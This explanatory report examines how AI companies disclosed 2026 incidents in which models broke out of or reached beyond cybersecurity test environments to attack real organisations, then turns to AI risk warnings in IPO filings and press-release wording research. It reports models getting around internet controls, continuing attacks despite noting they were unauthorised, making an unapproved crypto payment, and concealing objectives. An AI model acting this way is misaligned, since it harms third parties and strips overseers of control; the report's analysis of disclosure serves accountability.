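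Forrester's argument supports publishing more than it answers the complaint about indicators, because those critics wanted Anthropic to disclose more. Forrester thinks some people are wrong to expect AI companies to write like the best security vendors. That seems fair for a report on ordinary scams, but when a company accuses a foreign government of espionage, it is reasonable to expect the evidence a security vendor would normally provide.

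### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards and had tried to block their internet access. The models got around those controls and searched for the answers to the test.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's models began an attack on Hugging Face on July 11 and that Hugging Face shut them out two days later. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI realised this on July 20 and announced it the next day.

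Hugging Face had therefore described the attack before it had any reason to protect or blame OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had identified the intruder as an autonomous AI system and had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The public had no comparable account from the victims of the espionage campaign.

OpenAI (2026) titled its announcement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The title does not make clear that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", mentioned the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. The post ended by quoting Hugging Face's chief executive in favour of broad access to AI for defenders, a position that also suits Hugging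 Face's business of hosting AI models.

The announcement called one of the models "pre-release" and "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which made it sound like an upcoming product. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

OpenAI's longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, was much less flattering. The company disclosed that an internal team had seen a model reaching the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of what the models had been doing. Axios put this failure in the headline of its report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

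The models' behaviour was also less impressive than the July announcement suggested. Many of them already had the correct answer but continued the attack for days, gaining nothing, because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score the test. A company advertising its models would probably have left this out.

But the August post also called the models "powerful, persistent, and collaborative" and mentioned the capabilities of the upcoming Astra model. It made some reassuring claims too. OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and software setup used in ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the investigation.

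### Who checked OpenAI's account

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, examined the models' behaviour. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood states that the investigators took no payment and focused mostly on July 7 to 13. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions except what the report notes.

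They did not examine OpenAI's investigation, its planned improvements or the earlier incidents during training. The public therefore has independent evidence about how the models behaved during the attack, but depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why staff missed the warnings in May. OpenAI also had help from CrowdStrike, which has its own products to sell.

The incident had consequences that a company would be unlikely to seek. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that it led to new calls for restrictions on AI. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve relevant documents, an early sign of possible legal trouble. OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned run of that type was still on hold in late August. In Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face*,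 the analyst Holger Mueller concluded that OpenAI had made "serious configuration and oversight mistakes".

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests used a simulation that was supposed to be offline, but it had an internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the simulation.

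The earliest incidents took place in April. Anthropic had found all three incidents by July 24, contacted the organisations on July 27 and informed the public on July 30. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reported that one victim still hadn't heard from Anthropic when the company published its account.

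Anthropic found the three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 0.004%. It did not state how many of those runs had a working internet connection, so this percentage does not measure how often Claude attacks real companies.

Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then explained how its own incidents differed. It had found them in a "proactive" review, its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real. No victim had complained before the review, but it began only after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic warned that three incidents were too few to show that newer models behave better, yet it cited the newest model's behaviour as one reason for "cautious optimism".

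It also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The open connection supports that description, but in all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system, and no run stopped because of this.

Meta's case became public on August 5. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reported that Meta had "revealed" the break-in. *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), a CNN story published by ABC7 San Francisco, used the word "confirmed", which suggests that a reporter may have asked about it first. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a statement by Meta and a report by The Information based on unnamed sources. The reports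 don't establish whether Meta or the press disclosed the break-in first, and they don't give its date.

Meta blamed the incident on a mistake by Irregular and compared it to incidents at other companies. The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta promotes for programming, and that the model had altered the victim's internal systems.

Google confirmed its own case on September 18, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May, again during a test run by Irregular. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant AI companies in late July, so Google appears to have known for about seven weeks without telling the public.

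*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model took no information, and Sabin writes that it stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Google said it had contacted the affected organisations. Its vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the incidents showed the importance of training models "to behave responsibly" (i24NEWS, *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test*, 2026). TechSpot accused Google of keeping the matter "quiet for months" in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

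### "Escaped", "rogue" and "by mistake"

Reporters often described all these cases as escapes, although the term fits only OpenAI's. The headline *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) contradicts Anthropic's statement that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) has the same problem, though the article itself blames a mistake by Google's testing partner. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved neither a "sandbox escape" nor "a sophisticated cyber action".

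Calling an incident an escape rather than a configuration mistake makes the model look more powerful and its developer less careless, because it suggests that the model defeated a barrier. An anonymous source told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on how to run the tests, so Irregular may not deserve all the blame Meta placed on it.

Some headlines were too reassuring. Claims Journal wrote in its headline that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face "by mistake". OpenAI had not intended the attack, but the models' written reasoning included remarks such as "This is arguably unauthorized". The words "during testing" are accurate in all four cases but could make readers think the victims were simulated.

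### What the order of disclosure reveals

| Case | When it happened | Who told the public first | Delay | Outside check of the developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude | Detected in mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | About two months | None public |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From July 11, 2026 | Hugging Face, without knowing the cause | 5 days, or 10 until OpenAI's admission | METR and Redwood Research, for part of it |
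| Anthropic | From April 2026 | Anthropic | At least three months for the earliest | Still under discussion with METR at publication |
| Meta | Date not given | Meta or The Information | Unknown | None apparent |
| Google | May 2026 | Wall Street Journal | About four months | None apparent |

The time between an incident and its disclosure can misrepresent a company's openness, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't found. OpenAI went public one day after linking its models to the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic six days after finding its incidents. Google took seven weeks after discovery, which stands out more in this comparison than the four months between incident and disclosure do in the table. But late discovery may also reflect poor monitoring, so disclosing quickly afterwards doesn't excuse it.

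Speaking first is some evidence that a company was willing to disclose, but not that it had a free choice. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long, because the victim had already gone public and called the FBI. Anthropic had more freedom, because the victims it reached had noticed nothing and it could have told them privately. But Irregular knew about the incidents and worked for several competitors, so Anthropic had reason to expect the story to get out. Google's experience in September shows that this concern was realistic.

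The order of disclosure is also a poor guide to accuracy. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack on it, but did not know whose models had carried it out. When Anthropic became the first to disclose its own incidents, it also suggested how people should compare them with OpenAI's.

### Real worry or marketing?

The headline of Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* included the question "Real worry or marketing?" about Anthropic's July report. Irregular confirmed that the same security problems had caused both Anthropic's and Google's incidents, yet Anthropic published a long account and Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper found out. Google's silence suggests that stories of dangerous models are not reliably good for business.

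Anthropic may gain more than Google from admitting such incidents, because it sells itself partly on safety and transparency. A less commercial explanation is that Google may have thought it had less to disclose, since Gemini reportedly took nothing, whereas Anthropic's models obtained several hundred rows of data from a real company's database.

Google's silence could also be explained commercially, since it avoided bad publicity for a while. But if both publishing and keeping quiet count as evidence of marketing, no behaviour could count against the theory. The contents of a company's report are more informative. Anthropic emphasised in July that its models had used basic techniques against weak defences, which does little to promote their hacking skills. The passages about its newest model's good behaviour instead promote the idea that Claude is becoming safer.

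A disclosure can also look more sincere than it was because the incident disrupted the company's work. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic temporarily halted some training. OpenAI paused training too. Both companies might have had to do this even if they had kept the incidents secret. Publishing exposes a company to lawsuits, political pressure and lost customers, which it may accept if it expects a leak to be worse.

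Even with those limits, the 2026 reports are weaker evidence of promotion than Anthropic's 2025 espionage report, which described an attacker that the company had detected and stopped, then recommended its product for defence. The 2026 reports described harm that the developers' own tests had caused. OpenAI's July announcement is the closest to advertising because, alongside its admission, it praised the models' abilities and invited applications for access.

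OpenAI's later disclosures look less like advertising. In September, the company disclosed six more cases and introduced a new process for reporting problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October, its public list had grown to 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one incident, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website without permission. In another, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Both incidents are embarrassing, and neither would persuade many customers to buy a better hacking model. A regularly updated list could still help OpenAI look transparent.

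AISI, a public body, also had to report an accident of its own. Wondrasek reports in *What Happened When AI Models Escaped Safety Testing in July 2026* that AISI noticed unexpected activity during a test on July 28 and stopped the related tests within about an hour. Models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people or systems in 10 of 122 runs. AISI has a reputation to protect but no model to sell, so its disclosure shows that organisations can publish alarming incidents without a sales motive.

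These reports don't measure how many incidents went undetected. The victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and OpenAI didn't discover the cryptocurrency payment its model had made in June until September. A developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results could easily appear to have more dangerous models than a competitor that hardly looks.

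## Risk warnings from companies about to sell shares

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they admitted that their models had broken into other organisations. That summer they also warned that AI could become dangerous on a much larger scale, and asked governments to regulate it. Many people suspected that these warnings were really meant for investors.

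### From the June papers to the November listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the American public. OpenAI filed a confidential draft at about the same time. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that within the same fortnight both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown in AI development and released their most powerful models yet. By June 6, the suspicion of a sales motive had reached the headlines in Brennan's (2026) *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’*.

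The warnings intensified in September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in a widely shared post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted the companies to slow down voluntarily and favoured binding rules. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Sam Altman supported the idea, and both went to the United Nations to ask for oversight. The day before it reported on that trip, Fortune published a story headlined "What AI slowdown?" about their companies releasing competing models during a price war.

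Anthropic's draft prospectus leaked at the end of September, about four weeks before the company published it on October 26. An amendment in early November added the third-quarter results and new text on AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Its shares began trading on November 19 and closed that day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

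OpenAI has not listed its shares yet. The late-October newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) described the listing as "now expected next year", and the company does not appear to have published a prospectus since.

Both companies need a great deal of money. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at $895.4 billion, eleven times what it raised in November.

### What a risk-factor section is for

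The prospectus in an S-1 describes the business to investors and lists risk factors, meaning anything that could make the shares lose value. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the document misled them about something important, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company that listed a risk can answer that it told the buyers about it. Adding another risk takes almost no effort, so lawyers tend to include everything they can think of.

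A vague warning may not protect the company if the harm has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Facebook had described the misuse of users' data as a possibility when it had already occurred. Companies therefore have a legal reason to mention past incidents. Anthropic wrote that attackers "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" using AI.

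The length of a prospectus's risk section is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's products are. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX, which listed in June, used 38 pages out of more than 250. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares word counts and gives 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. The second-longest section in that comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, whose quantum computers few people consider a threat to civilisation.

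The government has not checked whether the warnings are accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the SEC has not approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

The most quoted statement in Anthropic's prospectus is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged this concern exists even "within our organization".

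Some less dramatic passages are more informative. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong goals could therefore undermine that work. Anthropic also wrote that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

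Before the prospectus was public, journalists wondered how lawyers would describe the risk of extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered a parody in which the company gives "no guarantee" that its products won't cause the collapse of civilisation. The State of AI, a small news site, predicted that the lawyers would describe the danger as a risk of regulatory trouble, damaged reputation and liability.

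That prediction was about half right. Anthropic kept the extinction language but did translate much of the rest into business risks. In a passage Ortutay quotes, the company warns that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. It says this could lead to safety incidents, "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", all of which could "adversely affect our business".

Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. The first of ten takeaways in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is almost the opposite complaint: Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The two judgements are compatible, because the prospectus is more alarming than other companies' prospectuses but milder than what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere.

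Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Ortutay reports that he also warned in September that AI might, within six to twelve months, be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Both statements are much more specific than "could pose". He does not always choose the most frightening wording, though. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that people should face the risks "squarely and without illusions" but avoid "doomerism", including a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI.

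When addressing customers, Anthropic emphasizes safety instead. It had launched Fable 5 as "safe for general use", and according to the headline of City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, it promoted its safeguards during the debate about extinction. These claims don't contradict its risk warnings, since a company's strongest safeguards yet can still prove inadequate. But a customer who read only the launch page would not learn that Anthropic doubts its future ability to measure what its models are doing.

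The founders' letter at the front of the prospectus links AI's dangers to the share sale most directly. The founders wrote that they started Anthropic largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Ortutay concludes that the company presents the share offering as a step towards reducing the risks. Anthropic's safety tests could not show that buying its shares makes AI safer, so this is another case of attaching a product to a finding.

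### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

On November 10, nine days before trading began, Anthropic amended the prospectus to state that it had met a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a safety policy that sets out thresholds and what the company must do about them. This threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development, and it applies if the company either observes a large enough acceleration or expects one. Anthropic wrote that it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

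A journalist could easily drop that condition and report that Claude is already accelerating its own development past the company's danger threshold. A sceptic could make the opposite mistake by quoting only Anthropic's statement that it had not observed this in current models. Readers also had reason to doubt the company's account of its progress, because METR had recently found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

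The company could have several motives for the statement. A cautious company would want to trigger its safeguards early. A company worried about lawsuits would want investors to know before they bought. Investors may also like to hear that progress is about to speed up. Mowshowitz reports that the business plan in the prospectus centers on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Reaching the danger threshold in the safety policy would therefore also be progress on the business plan.

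### The argument that danger sells

In a Fortune article from October, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Boston College communication professor Michael Serazio (2026) argues that extinction warnings help sell AI. He reasons that very valuable companies need to be selling very powerful technology, and that no technology could be more powerful than one that causes extinction. By this logic, AI that can wipe out civilisation can presumably also handle everyday tasks such as work emails.

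Coxon had written that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies, without accusing anyone of lying, that a warning can be sincere and also work as advertising, "intentional or not". This makes the argument more plausible but harder to test, because no evidence about what Amodei or Coxon believes could count against it.

Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and identified empowerment and efficiency among their themes. Neither theme depends on the product being dangerous. If danger sells AI, it probably does so mainly to investors and governments rather than consumers.

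Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, use the sociology of moral panics to reach a similar conclusion. In a typical moral panic, the press and public figures exaggerate the threat from a marginal group, experts offer solutions, and the authorities bring in controls that outlast the fear. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the panic about AI is inverted, because the people raising the alarm run the companies that make the product. They argue that saying a technology could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power", which raises its market value. They also think protesters unintentionally help the companies by treating "AI" as a single threatening agent, which is how the companies describe it.

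Luccioni and LaCroix explain why a company might benefit from fear, but they do not measure whether any company has. Their account also depends on the fear being out of proportion, which is the point in dispute. As they acknowledge in their introduction, some of the field's most respected researchers have also issued warnings, not only chief executives.

David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had criticised the blackmail test, focuses on what companies could gain from regulation rather than from sales. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing of the most advanced models, and let the government block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means companies shape regulation to serve themselves, usually by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. He had earlier dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work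 of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

In the same article, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, raised a different concern. She said that talk of extinction takes attention away from present dangers such as the military use of AI. The companies would find it much less comfortable to discuss those dangers.

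### Replies to the argument

The most careful reply came out before either company had filed. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rewrote several popular criticisms as premises and conclusions and checked each step, including the premise that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. They agreed that investment had risen, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the talk had caused this. They thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had both attracted investors and made more people worry about where AI was heading.

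They also noted that some warnings don't make AI sound all-powerful. For example, a model that helps a terrorist make a known pathogen would be frightening, but it wouldn't have to be a very good product.

A lack of evidence for a cause doesn't show that the cause is absent, and nobody seems to have looked for it very hard. Swoboda and colleagues were studying the public debate in general, so their paper offers little evidence about a company that issues a warning a few weeks before selling shares. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and so has its own reason to reject the criticism.

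Another reply is that the fear is much older than the products. Swoboda and colleagues trace the idea of a machine that repeatedly improves itself to a 1965 article by the mathematician I. J. Good, and Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence appeared in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Nobody invented the idea to sell shares in 2026, but companies could still use it for that purpose now.

The rules the companies requested would also cost them money. Amodei's plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. That would slow the work that Anthropic told investors its business depends on. The cost would be smaller if every competitor also had to wait, and a company already ahead might even prefer such a rule.

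Appearing dangerous has also had commercial drawbacks. The June export controls on Anthropic's models came while the company was preparing to list its shares. Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum as saying of the company's prospects, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk". The same report describes the Department of War moving at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. That loss is weaker evidence because it followed a dispute about how the military could use Claude, not a warning about extinction.

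### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, and a company could have several motives at once. They do predict somewhat different behaviour.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Similar warnings from any listed company with similar risks | Comparable companies leaving the risk out |
| Selling to investors | More alarm in documents written for investors | Milder language there than elsewhere |
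| Regulatory capture | Requests for rules that mainly hurt rivals and replace stricter ones | Requests that keep stricter rules and lawsuits possible |
| Sincere concern | Costly precautions, even when rivals don't take them | Precautions only when they cost nothing |

The legal explanation is the easiest to test, because many companies file similar documents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including an annual report from each. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 did not acknowledge any AI risk at all. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. (An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, and Saeri and colleagues state that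 it did not influence the results.)

If fear of lawsuits were enough to make companies warn about runaway AI, we would expect more of these developers to have done so. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and Anthropic had not listed and so were not in the sample, and because the law is stricter about a first share offering than about an annual report. A company that also sells phones or advertising may also reasonably think that misalignment matters less to its shareholders. Still, legal caution probably explains the length of Anthropic's list better than it explains why the list includes extinction. Anthropic's past public warnings may have made that risk hard to leave out.

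If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic was calmer about risk in the prospectus than its leaders were in essays and interviews, that is evidence against the prediction about selling to investors. The founders' letter is a partial exception. Investors may also have already read the essays, so the prospectus didn't need to repeat them.

The timing of the warnings is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks. The companies issued warnings close to their filings, but they also released new models in the same weeks, and Coxon's resignation set off much of the September debate. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. If a company warns constantly, some of its warnings will fall near a filing.

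Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter was reason enough to want its shares, so the successful listing does not show that danger attracted buyers. The record sum raised suggests, though, that 93 pages of risks did not frighten many investors away. Now that the shares trade every day, researchers could check how the price moves after a new warning, but they would have to separate the warning's effect from that of any model released with it.

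Some of Anthropic's requests are hard to explain as regulatory capture. In a policy proposal, Anthropic asks Congress not to override state laws unless federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest measures it recommends. Even then, it wants people to keep their right to sue under state law over matters the federal rules don't cover. A company seeking protection from regulation would more likely ask for one weak national rule and fewer lawsuits. But a company with $81 billion in new money can easily afford testing and licensed evaluators, while a smaller competitor might not be able to.

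The evidence for sincere concern is mixed. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had paused training of its most advanced models, which delays products, but the pause came after its models had attacked real organisations. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes how Anthropic has also let METR staff work inside the company and publish their conclusions without its approval. Anthropic can, however, require redactions in categories agreed beforehand.

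But Anthropic won't slow down alone, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The Straits Times (2026), which summarizes the leaked draft in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, likewise reports that the company stressed it must keep releasing models to stay competitive. Someone who sincerely feared AI might make the same choice, believing that stopping would only hand the lead to a less careful developer, and so might someone who didn't fear it at all. The refusal therefore doesn't show whether the company's concern is sincere, but it limits how much protection the public can expect from that concern, even if it is real.

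Employees also had a financial interest. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Coxon had resigned about two months earlier, which would be an unlikely way to promote a share sale, although former employees often keep their shares.

Darren Jones, a British politician, wrote in a letter quoted by City AM that the debate ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype", and that governments needed to step in either way.

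### The law on misleading safety statements

A company that exaggerates its safety can be sued, a more serious risk than the embarrassment it may face for exaggerating a danger. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deceived consumers about how safe ChatGPT was, particularly for children. No court has tested the claims yet. Neely, a former lawyer who now sells advice on AI governance, notes that the states allege the company made misleading statements about the model, rather than that the model is dangerous. OpenAI will presumably have to describe these suits in its own prospectus.

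Securities law punishes a company for hiding a problem that later lowers the share price, but rarely for being too gloomy. An exaggerated danger could still lead to a lawsuit if a company implied that its model had alarming abilities it lacked, and investors paid more for the shares because of them. Those investors could argue that the warning had misled them about the product.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of those models or about how they manage those risks. The wording covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect most honest mistakes and probably most sincere predictions of catastrophe.

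Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the law, which go up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue in about eight minutes. A shareholder lawsuit could cost far more, so a listed developer has a stronger financial reason to be careful about what it tells investors than about what it tells everyone else.

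## Experiments with the wording of press releases

Laws such as SB 53 apply to what a developer publishes, but most people read what journalists write about it. A developer or public institute that wants accurate coverage needs to know whether careful wording in its own publications makes the coverage more accurate. The best evidence comes from health research, where a group based at Cardiff University compared hundreds of press releases with the resulting news stories and then ran an experiment.

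### Exaggeration in university press releases

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths et al., 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the research papers behind them and 668 related news stories. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration: stronger advice than the paper gave, claims of causation when the study found only a correlation, and claims about humans based on studies of animals or cells. For example, a press release might claim that wine increases the risk of cancer when the paper reported only that wine drinkers had higher rates of it.

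Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from the same universities, issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015.

| Exaggeration | Year of releases | Releases that contained it | News that contained it, if the release did | News that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
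| Causation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causation | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Relevance to humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Relevance to humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causation and relevance to humans held up well, but the result for advice did not. Bratton and colleagues think this is because exaggerated advice is hard to define. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a journalist sensibly warned readers not to eat too much, they counted the warning as an exaggeration.

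The 33% figure for causation includes some changes that readers hardly notice, such as replacing "linked to" with "might increase". Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that a reanalysis ignoring such changes put the figure at 19%. But both studies compared releases with the papers, and some papers exaggerate too.

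Scientists usually help to write university press releases and approve them before publication, so Sumner and colleagues hold scientists, rather than press officers, mostly responsible for exaggeration in them. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) found that only about 7% of British and Dutch health stories contained a new quote from an outside expert, and that those stories exaggerated causation less often than the others.

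### Exaggeration, caveats and coverage

Exaggerated releases did not get significantly more coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims made the news, compared with 50% of the others. In the replication, the figures were 57% and 56%.

Exaggeration may still help a press release get news coverage. Exaggerated releases were covered at least slightly more often in all six comparisons across the two studies, and each comparison was too imprecise to rule out a gain of 20 percentage points. Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of 129 releases in which the exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news. But many releases that didn't exaggerate were covered too, so a press office doesn't have to exaggerate to get attention.

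Caveats did not seem to discourage news coverage either. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, combined the 2011 university releases with 534 from scientific journals. Among releases about correlational research, 63% of those with a caveat about causation made the news, compared with 47% of those without one. Press officers may have added caveats mainly when they already expected a lot of interest, so the caveats may not have increased coverage.

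In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) added and removed caveats in press releases, and asked 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom to judge which releases deserved a story. Neither caveats nor cautious headlines made a significant difference to their choices. The students cared much more about whether a topic was appealing, new or relevant to a large audience. Working editors might have chosen differently.

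In the same paper, ordinary readers thought researchers sounded less confident when a story included a caveat, but found the story just as interesting. Even a caveat that made little sense had this effect if it began with a phrase like "One limitation". Readers may therefore notice that researchers are being cautious without understanding the limitation.

### The randomised trial

The studies of real news could not prove that press releases caused the exaggeration, because a dramatic paper might lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently in the same way. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of wording directly in a trial with nine British press offices at journals, universities and research funders.

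The press offices sent in 312 releases shortly before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. They suggested two kinds of change:

- Matching claims to evidence: if a study had only observed that wine drinkers get more cancer, the headline and main claim should say that wine "may increase" the risk. If the study was an experiment, they could say that wine does increase it.
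- Adding an explicit statement: the release should explain whether this type of study can show cause and effect. For most releases this was a caveat, because most of the studies were observational.

One group got the first change, one got the second and one got both. The control group got an irrelevant edit, such as "drink" instead of "beverage". Press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. The researchers then collected 2,257 news items about the studies.

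The researchers analysed the results in two ways, which medical researchers also use when some patients don't take their pills. The intention-to-treat analysis compared the releases by assigned group, even if the press office had rejected every suggestion. The as-treated analysis compared releases that went out with the recommended wording with releases that didn't, regardless of their assigned group or who had written the wording.

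| Result | Intention-to-treat: change suggested or not | As-treated: wording present or not |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% against 52% | 60% against 32% |
| Main claim in the news matched the evidence | 62% against 60% | 67% against 39% |
| News included a statement about causation | 15% against 10% | 20% against almost 0% |
| Release with matched claims made the news | 55% against 55% | No significant difference |
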